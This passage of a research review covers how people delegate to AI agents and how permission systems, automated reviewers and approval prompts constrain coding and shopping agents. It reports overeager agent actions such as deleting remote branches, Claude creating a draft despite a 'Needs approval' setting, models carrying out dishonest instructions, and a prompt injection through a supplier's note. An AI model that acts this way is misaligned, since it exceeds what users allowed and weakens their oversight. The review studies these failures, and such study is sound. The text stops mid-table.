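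In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs for the user with its own key once she consents. Merchants accept this signature because the company is on a list they trust, so they rely on the company's word that she agreed.

How long a mandate lasts also matters. AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. An hour is enough for shoes that are in stock, but the documentation also gives the example of an order to buy shoes once the price falls below $100. That could take months, and the user may have bought a different pair by then. A payment mandate can also recur, such as monthly up to 12 times. A manager who signs one for a year of client visits decides "whether" only once and has to remember having made that decision.

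In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the user and each company saw. They would show whether the manager approved the non-refundable fare itself or only conditions that the fare met. The payment networks then decide who pays.

The standard is still changing. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure sign-in standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group there will draw on both AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is drafting its own framework. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), it would let the companies in a card payment find out what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants and card issuers don't routinely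 exchange this information today, so in most purchases the seller never receives the limits a person gives her agent.

### What people want to keep

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 adults about tasks drawn from 45 scenarios, ranging from adjusting the heating to getting support in emotional distress. Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of their 2,601 answers and none of it in 16.0%. They wanted automation least in mental health. On scales from 1 to 5, they trusted an AI agent (3.02) less than a human worker (3.41) or a team of a human and an AI (3.43).

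Among the usable open answers, 66.2% asked the AI to help or work alongside them, 48.0% asked it to carry out the task, and 25.6% asked for both. For scheduling appointments, 76.8% wanted it to carry out the task. One person wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then "show [them] proof that it did". That person asked for a report on the action but not for a chance to approve it.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep the final say over important decisions. However, few answers to the open question explicitly reserved a final say for people, and none of the rating questions covered who should have it. The researchers recommend measuring authority separately in future. The open answers may also understate how much control the general public wants, because only people who wanted at least some AI involvement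 saw the question, and most of the sample used language models often.

Workers seem to want more involvement than experts think is necessary. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) had 1,500 American workers and 52 AI experts rate the level of human involvement for 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The scale runs from H1 (the agent handles the task alone) through H3 (an equal partnership) to H5 (the agent can't function without continuous human involvement). Workers chose the same level as experts for 26.9% of the tasks, a higher level for 47.5%, and a lower level for about a quarter. An equal partnership was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the occupations.

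The experts put travel agents among the 16 occupations whose tasks an AI could mostly handle alone. They rated the tasks in early 2025, and AI agents have become much more capable since. If workers' wishes have stayed about the same, the gap has probably grown.

It is less clear that the workers were asking for authority. Shao and colleagues call their rating the "desired" level, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who thinks AI makes mistakes would give a high rating even if she would happily hand over the task once it stopped making them. Lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability was the most common concern among workers who expressed one. Others had reasons that better technology wouldn't remove. In arts, design and media, workers favoured automation for only 17.1% of tasks, and several said they would use AI to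 organise their work but wanted to create the content themselves. They wanted to keep control over how the work was done, and a right to approve the result would be a poor substitute for that.

### Rules, examples and goals

The form of an instruction can also change what a person is willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes a task in which people see the roll of a die and report the number. They earn more money for reporting higher numbers, so they have a reason to lie. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

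Those who delegated gave instructions in one of three ways. They could write rules that specified what the machine should report for each roll. They could choose examples for it to learn from, some honest and some not. Or they could set a goal somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. When they delegated the reporting to a machine, roughly 75% were honest if they gave it explicit rules, but only 12% to 16% were if they gave it a goal. The results for examples fell in between. To cheat through rules, a person has to write down the lie, for instance that the machine should report a six when the die shows a two, whereas with a goal she only has to ask for more profit. People asked for more cheating through examples and goals than through rules, whether they had to delegate or chose to.

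In further experiments, people gave instructions in ordinary language to human delegates and to language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding specific prohibitions to the models' instructions reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

The stakes were small, and a dial with profit at one end may encourage cheating more openly than most products do. But the comparison between the three forms is still informative because the task and the rewards were the same and only the way of instructing the machine differed. A manager might well write "make sure the firm gets the full $4,000 back" even if they would never write "forge a receipt".

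These results weaken an assumption behind most of the designs above, that a person who decides whether an agent acts will use that decision to hold it to her own standards. If she leaves the means open, she may avoid thinking about means she would reject if she had to name them. A design could counter this by showing her the questionable step before it happens, as AP2 does when it shows her the exact basket. A mandate with conditions is closer to giving the machine a goal, but the conditions are explicit and she has to sign them.

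### Do people choose well what to hand over?

Control over delegation is more useful to people who delegate the right tasks. Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people classify images with an AI that was better at the task. In one arrangement the AI decided which images to pass to the person, and in another the person decided which to pass to the AI. The pair outperformed the AI working alone only when the AI delegated.

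The participants sensibly kept the images they felt sure about and passed the rest to the AI. This failed because they couldn't tell which images they were good at, not because of any hostility to the AI.

Choosing which cases to delegate improves the results only if the person knows which ones she is likely to get wrong. Suppose an AI gets 80% of cases right, easy or hard, while a person gets 95% of the easy half right and 50% of the hard half. If she keeps the easy cases and delegates the hard ones, the pair gets 87.5% right. If she can't tell them apart and delegates half at random, they get about 76% right, which is worse than giving everything to the AI.

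Classifying images gives people little feedback, so a manager who has booked trips for years probably judges her own ability better than the participants judged theirs. But she also has to judge the agent's ability, which has become harder since 2022 because a current agent does many things with uneven reliability, while the AI in the experiment did only one.

The surveys suggest that people's desire to automate a task is only weakly related to AI's ability to do it. Across the 844 tasks, Shao and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.17 between how much workers wanted to automate a task and how capable the experts thought AI was at it. Workers were less keen to automate a task if they enjoyed it or might lose their jobs without it, and both are good reasons to keep a task that an agent could do well.

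Trust is a more doubtful guide. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, it was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to hand over. Each extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more automation on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjusting for other factors. Trust is a sound guide if it matches the agent's reliability, but participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* easily trusted plausible plans that were wrong. People also have to choose which agent to trust. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which agents negotiated purchases with each other, and consumers represented by weaker models systematically got worse deals. A manager who sees only that her agent booked a flight for $900 wouldn't know that a better agent would have paid $800.

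Fügener and colleagues also found that letting the AI decide which cases to give to people improved performance, even when the people weren't very good at the task. A firm that cared only about accuracy would therefore let the agent choose what the manager sees, but she would then lose the decision that the designs in this section are meant to leave with her. If she wants to keep that decision without causing more mistakes, she needs to find out how her own choices turn out, for instance by sometimes comparing a trip she booked herself with what the agent would have booked.

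## How do permission systems hold an AI agent to what was allowed?

Software can hold an agent to its task in three ways. It can limit what the agent can reach, either with credentials that open only certain accounts or with a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains only certain files and network connections. It can show a permission prompt, so that a specific action runs only if a person allows it. Or it can use automated review, in which a second model or program allows or blocks actions in the person's place.

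Restricting the manager's card to two booking sites limits what her trip agent can reach. A message asking her to approve the $1,400 ticket is a permission prompt. In automated review, a second model compares the ticket with her request and can block the purchase.

Most products combine these methods. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Of these, 16 let users limit what the agent can reach, 15 ask for approval during the work, and 14 let users write policies. The paper concluded that no product relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Developers have since moved some way towards relying on a model alone. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would use automated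 review instead of asking the user.

### Two separate settings in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for what the agent can do and another for when it must ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls them the sandbox mode and the approval policy. Users can combine them freely, with quite different results:

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Ask on request | Codex reads files, and asks before it edits, runs commands or uses the network |
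| Read only | Never ask | Codex reads files and can do nothing else |
| Write in the project folder | Ask on request | Codex edits and runs commands in the folder, and asks before it leaves the folder or uses the network |
| Write in the project folder | Never ask | Codex does what it can inside the folder |
| Full access | Never ask | Codex can do anything the user's account can do |

"Never ask" is therefore the safest policy in one row and the most dangerous in another, because an agent that never asks may have no power to do harm or may have no limits at all. Counting a product's permission prompts doesn't show which.

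The operating system enforces the sandbox, so the sandbox works even if the model misunderstands its task. OpenAI explains that it also covers any programs the agent's commands start. Otherwise, an agent could get round a limit on its editing tool by writing a program to do the editing.

The agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" tried to delete versions of the code on a shared server. If Codex tried to run the same command with its usual settings for a project, it would have to ask the user first, because the command needs the network, which is off by default. The command couldn't run if the user had chosen "never ask", but it would run and delete the branches if the user had chosen full access.

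Narrow credentials would stop the command at the server. If the agent's login lets it read the shared code but not change it, the server rejects the deletion regardless of the settings on the user's computer.

A permission prompt leaves the decision to the user, who has to notice that the branches are on the server. Codex also keeps a project's version history read-only, so deleting a local branch should produce a prompt too. The user then sees similar requests for the deletion she wanted and the one she didn't, which makes the difference harder to notice.

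Users can also send these requests to a reviewing model. Codex's reviewer estimates how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. It always refuses critical risks, and it allows high-risk actions only with enough authorisation. The vague phrase "old branches" probably isn't clear enough. Switching reviewers doesn't change the sandbox's limits, as OpenAI points out, so the model decides the requests that the user would otherwise have decided.

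None of this helps if the user has already turned on network access so the agent can download updates. Deleting the remote branches may then no longer cross a boundary, and if it doesn't, neither the user nor the reviewer is told about it. Codex can restrict network access to named sites, but the site that supplies the updates may also host the branches.

### Passing on less than one holds

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, each of which needs its own permissions. Security engineers apply the principle of least privilege, giving each program only the access its job requires. For AI agents, Ibrahim and Li (2026) write in *Overlaying Governance*, this means that somebody must delegate authority explicitly, that the authority must be limited and depend on the circumstances, and that people must be able to audit it and control how agents pass it on.

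In a chain of agents, the grant also has to shrink at every step, a property called attenuation. If *S*₁ is the set of things the first agent may do, *S*₂ the set for the agent it delegates to, and so on, then each set must lie inside the one before:

*S*₃ ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁.

For the business trip, the trip agent might pass the hotel to a second agent, which passes the payment to a third.

| | Trip agent | Hotel agent | Payment agent |
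|---|---|---|---|
| **May spend** | $4,000 | $900 | One charge of $620 |
| **May use** | Two booking sites | One of those sites | One hotel's page on that site |
| **May disclose** | Name and passport number | Name | Name |
| **Permission ends** | Friday | Tonight | In ten minutes |

If the payment agent goes wrong, the firm loses at most $620, and nobody learns the passport number. The manager didn't have to foresee the payment agent, because no agent below the trip agent can have more permissions than she gave the trip agent.

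Attenuation alone doesn't enforce a limit on the total, however. Suppose the trip agent allows the hotel agent and a flight agent $3,000 each. Each allowance is below $4,000, but they total $6,000. A budget needs one shared balance that every agent in the chain draws on.

The usual technology for lending access works badly for such chains. Under OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to see your calendar" screens, a service issues a token that lists what the app may do. Ibrahim and Li object that a token's contents are fixed once it is issued, while agents come up with actions that nobody listed. A chain of agents also needs tokens nested inside tokens. Ibrahim and Li propose recording each delegation as a link in a graph, with conditions such as "expires in 10 seconds", and checking the links again at every request. If the manager cancels the trip at noon, the payment agent's request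 at 12:01 should fail because its authority no longer traces back to her.

The method has been proven to preserve an organisation's existing access rules, and its speed has been measured on large artificial examples. It controls which resources an agent may use and under what conditions, but it can't determine whether a $620 room is the one the manager would have wanted.

A related problem arises when one agent gives another a job. The second agent receives the job where a user's request would normally be, so any task looks fully authorised to it. Anthropic therefore reviews the job at the handover, when it can still be recognised as the first agent's own idea. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation for Claude Code, the review also covers each of the second agent's actions and, when it finishes, its whole history. A problem found at that last stage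 only adds a warning to the results, since the actions have already happened.

### What an approval is attached to

A person who clicks "allow" approves a command, a change to a file, a plan or an effect, depending on the product, and what she approves may not be what she cares about.

A user asked to approve a command sees the exact text that will run, but the same text can do different things at different times. For example, programmers often store a folder's name in a variable and write a command that deletes everything in whichever folder the variable names. If the variable is empty, the command deletes everything on the computer that it can reach. For this reason, Claude Code treats such commands as attempts to delete a critical location. Its automated review also blocks forced deletions when it can't determine which folder a variable names, until the user names the folder or the agent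 writes the full location into the command.

A user reviewing a file change sees which lines will be different, but perhaps not what they will do later. Many projects contain instructions that a server runs automatically whenever someone uploads new code. An agent could add a line there that sends a password to an outside service, which would do no harm until the server ran it. Claude Code's review blocks such an upload unless the user, when approving it, named "the execution effect, not only the commit or push" (a commit is a saved set of changes, and a push uploads them), because a user who said "yes, upload it" hasn't agreed to send out the password.

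Approving a plan covers more at once but leaves out whatever the agent finds later, such as the fare conditions. Approving an effect, such as "spend up to $1,400 on a ticket we can get refunded", comes closest to what the manager wants to decide. But somebody has to work out beforehand whether a click will have that effect and whether it will also do something else, such as start a membership.

When a user tells the software to stop asking about a type of command, the approval can also come to cover later actions the user didn't intend. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with the word "python". Python is a programming language, so this approves any program the agent writes in it. One user had set a rule that always allowed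 Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. These users probably had some routine job in mind, but their rules applied to any command with matching wording, whatever it was for.

Claude Code's review lets some permissions lapse when circumstances change. If it has allowed a connection to a website, it reuses that decision only until new material enters the conversation, and then checks again. A restriction lasts until the user lifts it. If a user says "wait until I review before deploying", the agent can't lift the restriction by deciding that the user has done the review. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, so it can be lost if Claude Code drops the user's sentence when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action outright.

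### How Claude Code reviews an action

Anthropic introduced this review, called auto mode, in March 2026. An action passes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that search files. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow every program, like the one about "python".
2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder.
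3. It sends everything else to a fast filter. A model answers only yes or no to whether to block the action, under an instruction to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter says to block, the model gets the same material again and reasons through it before it decides.

The model receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions from a stranger. When Anthropic tried also giving the model the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the model did worse at catching overeager steps. When it received only the actions, it missed the fewest overeager steps but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

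This leaves the reviewer without some facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since made the software supply a few facts itself. For example, Claude Code checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and gives the reviewer the result.

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real overeager actions, which staff had refused or flagged afterwards.

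| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The filter alone would have blocked 850 of the 10,000 ordinary actions. The reasoning step reduces this to 40, but it also allows some actions that the filter had rightly blocked. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because users who face constant interruptions tend to switch the checks off.

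The 17% amounts to about nine actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and a model might find it harder to recognise the overeager steps that people missed.

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the reviewer misjudged the user's consent. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated this as permission for the next one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

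Anthropic says the review is clearly better for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for someone who approves every action carefully. It still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

The reviewer has improved since March, though it's hard to say by how much. It now runs on a newer model and has a much longer list of actions to block. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks before and after one round of changes, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were malicious by design, while the 52 actions came from an agent trying to help, so the 7% isn't an updated figure for the 17%.

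When the reviewer blocks something, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent carries on working. In March, Anthropic ended such sessions instead.

### When the approver is also a model

OpenAI's reviewer works on the same principle but sees less. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues counted 9,280 that stayed in the sandbox and never reached the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the ordinary settings, a person would have had to answer 720 questions instead of three.

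Most of the requests were harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve most of them, and a 99% approval rate is little evidence of carelessness. The reviewer's refusal rate on artificial cases in which an agent overreached, 90.3%, is more informative. That rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's figure, because OpenAI's team wrote its cases and Anthropic's came from real sessions.

Codex's reviewer sees only actions that reach outside the sandbox, so the choice of sandbox also determines what gets reviewed. If a folder inside the sandbox holds the only copy of some passwords, Codex can delete it while tidying up, without review. Claude Code sends most commands to its reviewer wherever they act, and by default the reviewer blocks commands that would permanently destroy files that existed before the session.

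Two reasons favor separating the reviewer from the agent. Training pushes the agent to finish the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues think this makes it tend to treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and its developer can test and improve it on that one question.

But the reviewer is a language model too. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its reviewer as another Codex agent with a narrower job. If both models learned from similar material, they may misread "clean up my branches" in the same way, and the review would then add little. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer stops the agent from passing on its misreading, but the reviewer can still make the same mistake on its own.

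Wang and colleagues make a stronger objection, that a model can't recover information the user never gave. Whether an action is acceptable may depend on who else uses a server or how much risk the user tolerates, and even a more intelligent model couldn't find this in a one-line request. They conclude that people have to remain part of the decision. In support, they pointed out that none of the 21 products relied on a model to infer what the user wanted, but this evidence is out of date, because two of the leading coding agents now offer reviewers that do so. Their argument still fits the March results well, because the reviewer failed on consent.

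A reviewer could recognise when information is missing and ask for it, so the user need not answer every question. The manager's reviewer can't know whether she minds a non-refundable fare, but it could notice that she never said. Anthropic's rule that whatever the user hasn't authorised is unauthorised encourages the reviewer to do this, though it evidently doesn't always work.

Automated review also changes what the user decides. A model answers the prompts, so she chooses a policy or keeps the developer's defaults instead of allowing or refusing particular actions. She can take back particular decisions by setting rules. In Claude Code, a rule to ask before any upload produces a prompt even in auto mode, and a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, except to a command that ends the conversation. Users also have to change the mode themselves, because telling Claude in the chat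 to change it has no effect. The agent therefore can't choose who approves its actions, and anyone who wants to keep authority over delegation should ask for at least that.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that theirs isn't meant to stop a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or do its work inside the sandbox.

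### What users can see and change

A right to set permissions is less useful if the settings don't do what their labels suggest. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

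They argue that no single rule can suit every user. In their example, a developer lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it would still share too much for someone who never wants an agent to send those details.

The 21 proposals have three main goals. Twelve spare users effort, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting the rules from the request. Eleven state the rules precisely and formally. Twelve enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. No system does all three, which is perhaps unsurprising, since ordinary language is easy for users because it leaves so much unsaid. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

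The commercial agents handled later changes better, but they mostly offered users a choice between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely inspect. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users for every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex let users turn automated review on or off, but only for all tools at once.

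Each tool in the Claude chatbot could be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though drafting emails was set to "Needs approval". Its log recorded that no approval was required, and when researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

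The user had chosen a setting under which she was supposed to be asked for approval, but a model decided that she didn't need to be asked. She couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool altogether. A draft does little harm, though, and someone who asks for one has arguably approved it. In October, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most Claude apps, which should at least make it clearer to users that a model is deciding for them.

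Michael and Roesner found a different fault in Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. Once a user had let it read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to withdraw that permission from within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it and could use it again if reopened. Users could still decide whether to start the agent, but they had lost some of their control over stopping it.

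### Rules that people write for themselves

Users could avoid both constant prompts and an opaque reviewer by writing their own rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. They supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of emails, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

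One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight of the necessary actions run and passed the other ten to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and looking at private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

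| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment for the order and type of action, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in every group.

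Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran because of an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most of the decisions during the day.

Every attempt the assistant made to read private information that day was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate request. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed. Participants couldn't know that no legitimate request was coming, so "ask" was a reasonable choice, but it protected them only if they were ready to refuse.

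Yan's experiment can't settle why this group approved more of the overreaching actions they saw, 66.8% compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. It may be partly because those who felt strongly had chosen "never" and so saw no prompt, leaving more relaxed participants to answer. That can't fully explain the difference, because the group also blocked less overall, even counting the actions their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people also feel already protected when a prompt comes from a rule they set.

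The experiment is also weak evidence about automated review of the kind in Claude Code. The model had made its choices beforehand, and it passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants without blocking any, so every refusal in that group came from a person. The day was also imaginary, with no real money or messages at stake, and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. The result was similar without them, but that left only 16 people in that group.

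Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, with no reliable difference between the groups. So asking staff whether they felt in control of their agents would not have shown a firm which arrangement protected staff.

Rules of this kind also need software that can identify which actions spend money or delete something. Yan built a version that sorts tools by their descriptions, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Because it sorts tools by what they can do in general, it would treat a refundable booking and a non-refundable one the same way.

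Yan suggests showing people, before they choose a rule, examples of what it would send back to them for a decision, and offering narrower rules based on their earlier answers. After a few trips, the manager might always allow refundable fares under $500, never allow her agent to give a passport number to anyone but an airline, and keep "ask" for the rest. She would then see fewer prompts, but her agent would still ask her before buying a non-refundable ticket.

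## Do people use the power to refuse?

A rule that makes the agent ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket protects the manager only if she sometimes says no. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. When Claude Code shows them a plan instead, they reject it 39% of the time.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, a rate that could come from careful or careless review. If only one request in 100 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and these users would be refusing too often. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably safe and routine, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve requests without reading them. To tell which it is, one has to know whether the 3% that users refuse are the ones they should refuse.

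The rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command and another 43% whose rules cover a whole programming language, which in practice is nearly the same. A quarter of interactive sessions start with ordinary prompts switched off. In those sessions, the user has little control beyond starting and interrupting the agent.

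People may reject more plans partly because plans are more often wrong than single commands, and because people who ask for a plan first presumably intend to read it. A plan also comes once, in ordinary language, before the agent has changed anything. Someone who rejects it loses little, since the agent can write another. But they may still want the task done, so the 39% is mostly evidence that people have views about how the agent should work.

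### A planted dangerous command

To test whether people notice a request they should refuse, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They coded in an environment built for the study, on projects that weren't their own. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

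The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Automated review stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that automated review let through. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

The off-switch example shows how little such a reviewer adds. There, acting alone was worth 2 and asking a perfect judge was worth 6. Letting every bad action through would cost 4 (10 points with probability 0.4), so a judge who passes every good action and stops 13.6% of the bad ones makes asking worth

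6 − 4 × (1 − 0.136) = 2.54.

Bad actions are presumably much rarer in real coding than in that example. If one action in 100 were bad, a perfect judge would add 0.1 points per question, and a judge like these testers would add about 0.014. A user who finds each click slightly annoying could then reasonably stop answering, unless a bad action can do far more harm than a good one helps, as it can when the agent is able to delete a company's database.

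There are good reasons to distrust the 13.6% figure. Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful to customers if it can work for hours without interruption. The testers also worked in a disposable environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have concluded, correctly, that a destructive command couldn't hurt anybody. But people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual. The figure is probably a poor estimate of how often people protect their own files, but it is better evidence that an approval step can appear to work while stopping very little.

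The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that automated reviewers in three products approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when the request didn't state its limits.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for instance, scored 7 out of 10 for severity. The AI caused harm at least that severe, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. The rate was higher with manual approval at every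 severity level Anthropic tested.

These sessions involved real projects, which answers one objection to the tester study, but users weren't randomly assigned to manual or automated review. Anthropic advises users to review changes to live systems personally, so manual sessions may have included more of the work that could cause serious harm. The sample also contains only sessions that the safety systems had flagged, and those systems may not flag both kinds equally well. The comparison therefore can't show that automated review caused the lower rate, but it also doesn't support the idea that manual approval is safer as people actually use it.

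Anthropic cited these results when it made automated review the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start with automated review from version 2.1.283. Most new users will rarely see individual commands to approve or refuse, so they will never build a habit of doing so.

### Tired or badly informed?

Testers refused less often as their sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while automated review did equally well throughout. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session rather than the same person over time.

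Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works out what would follow if a reviewer's attention ran out. A guard program scores 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to a person. She catches a dangerous action with probability

*r*(*ℓ*) = max{0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)},

where *ℓ* is the number of requests she has reviewed and *C* is the number she can review before she starts to tire. If *C* is 25, she catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

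If the guard sends the person too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through. If it sends too many, she tires and lets them through herself. With *C* at 25, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the guard sent her 64% of all actions, but 57% got through when it sent her everything. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. When the guard sent her 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden among 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent her only 26% of them, she stopped every attack until the number of harmless actions reached about 100.

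Turan is a simulation that assumes the fatigue curve, so a firm can't use its results to determine how many prompts are too many. Its fresh reviewer also never makes a mistake, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session. Fatigue can explain the later fall to 5%, but not why they started so far below 100%, unless they already had a habit of clicking through prompts from their everyday work. If they didn't, showing people fewer prompts would solve only a small part of the problem.

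Programmers mention both tiredness and haste. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said they had three hours to deliver some code and shipped it unread once it worked in a test.

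These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people seldom exaggerate how careless they are. Salerno and colleagues use the accounts to warn about some proposed systems that learn what to allow in future from a user's past approvals, because a long run of approvals may only show that the user was tired or in a hurry.

Someone who reads every prompt may still not know what she is approving. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing their access to files, most of them from the site where programmers report software faults. The reports cover wiped drives, leaked passwords, and weaknesses that hadn't yet done any harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports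 involved both problems.

Reports like these can't show how often prompts fail, because someone who refuses a harmful command in time has nothing to report. The user also wasn't the most common cause. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures of the software around it contributed to 218. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved a permanent loss.

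Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people refuse more often when an approval prompt gives more information. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

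Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Hossain and colleagues divided them into four groups of 20 that saw different prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
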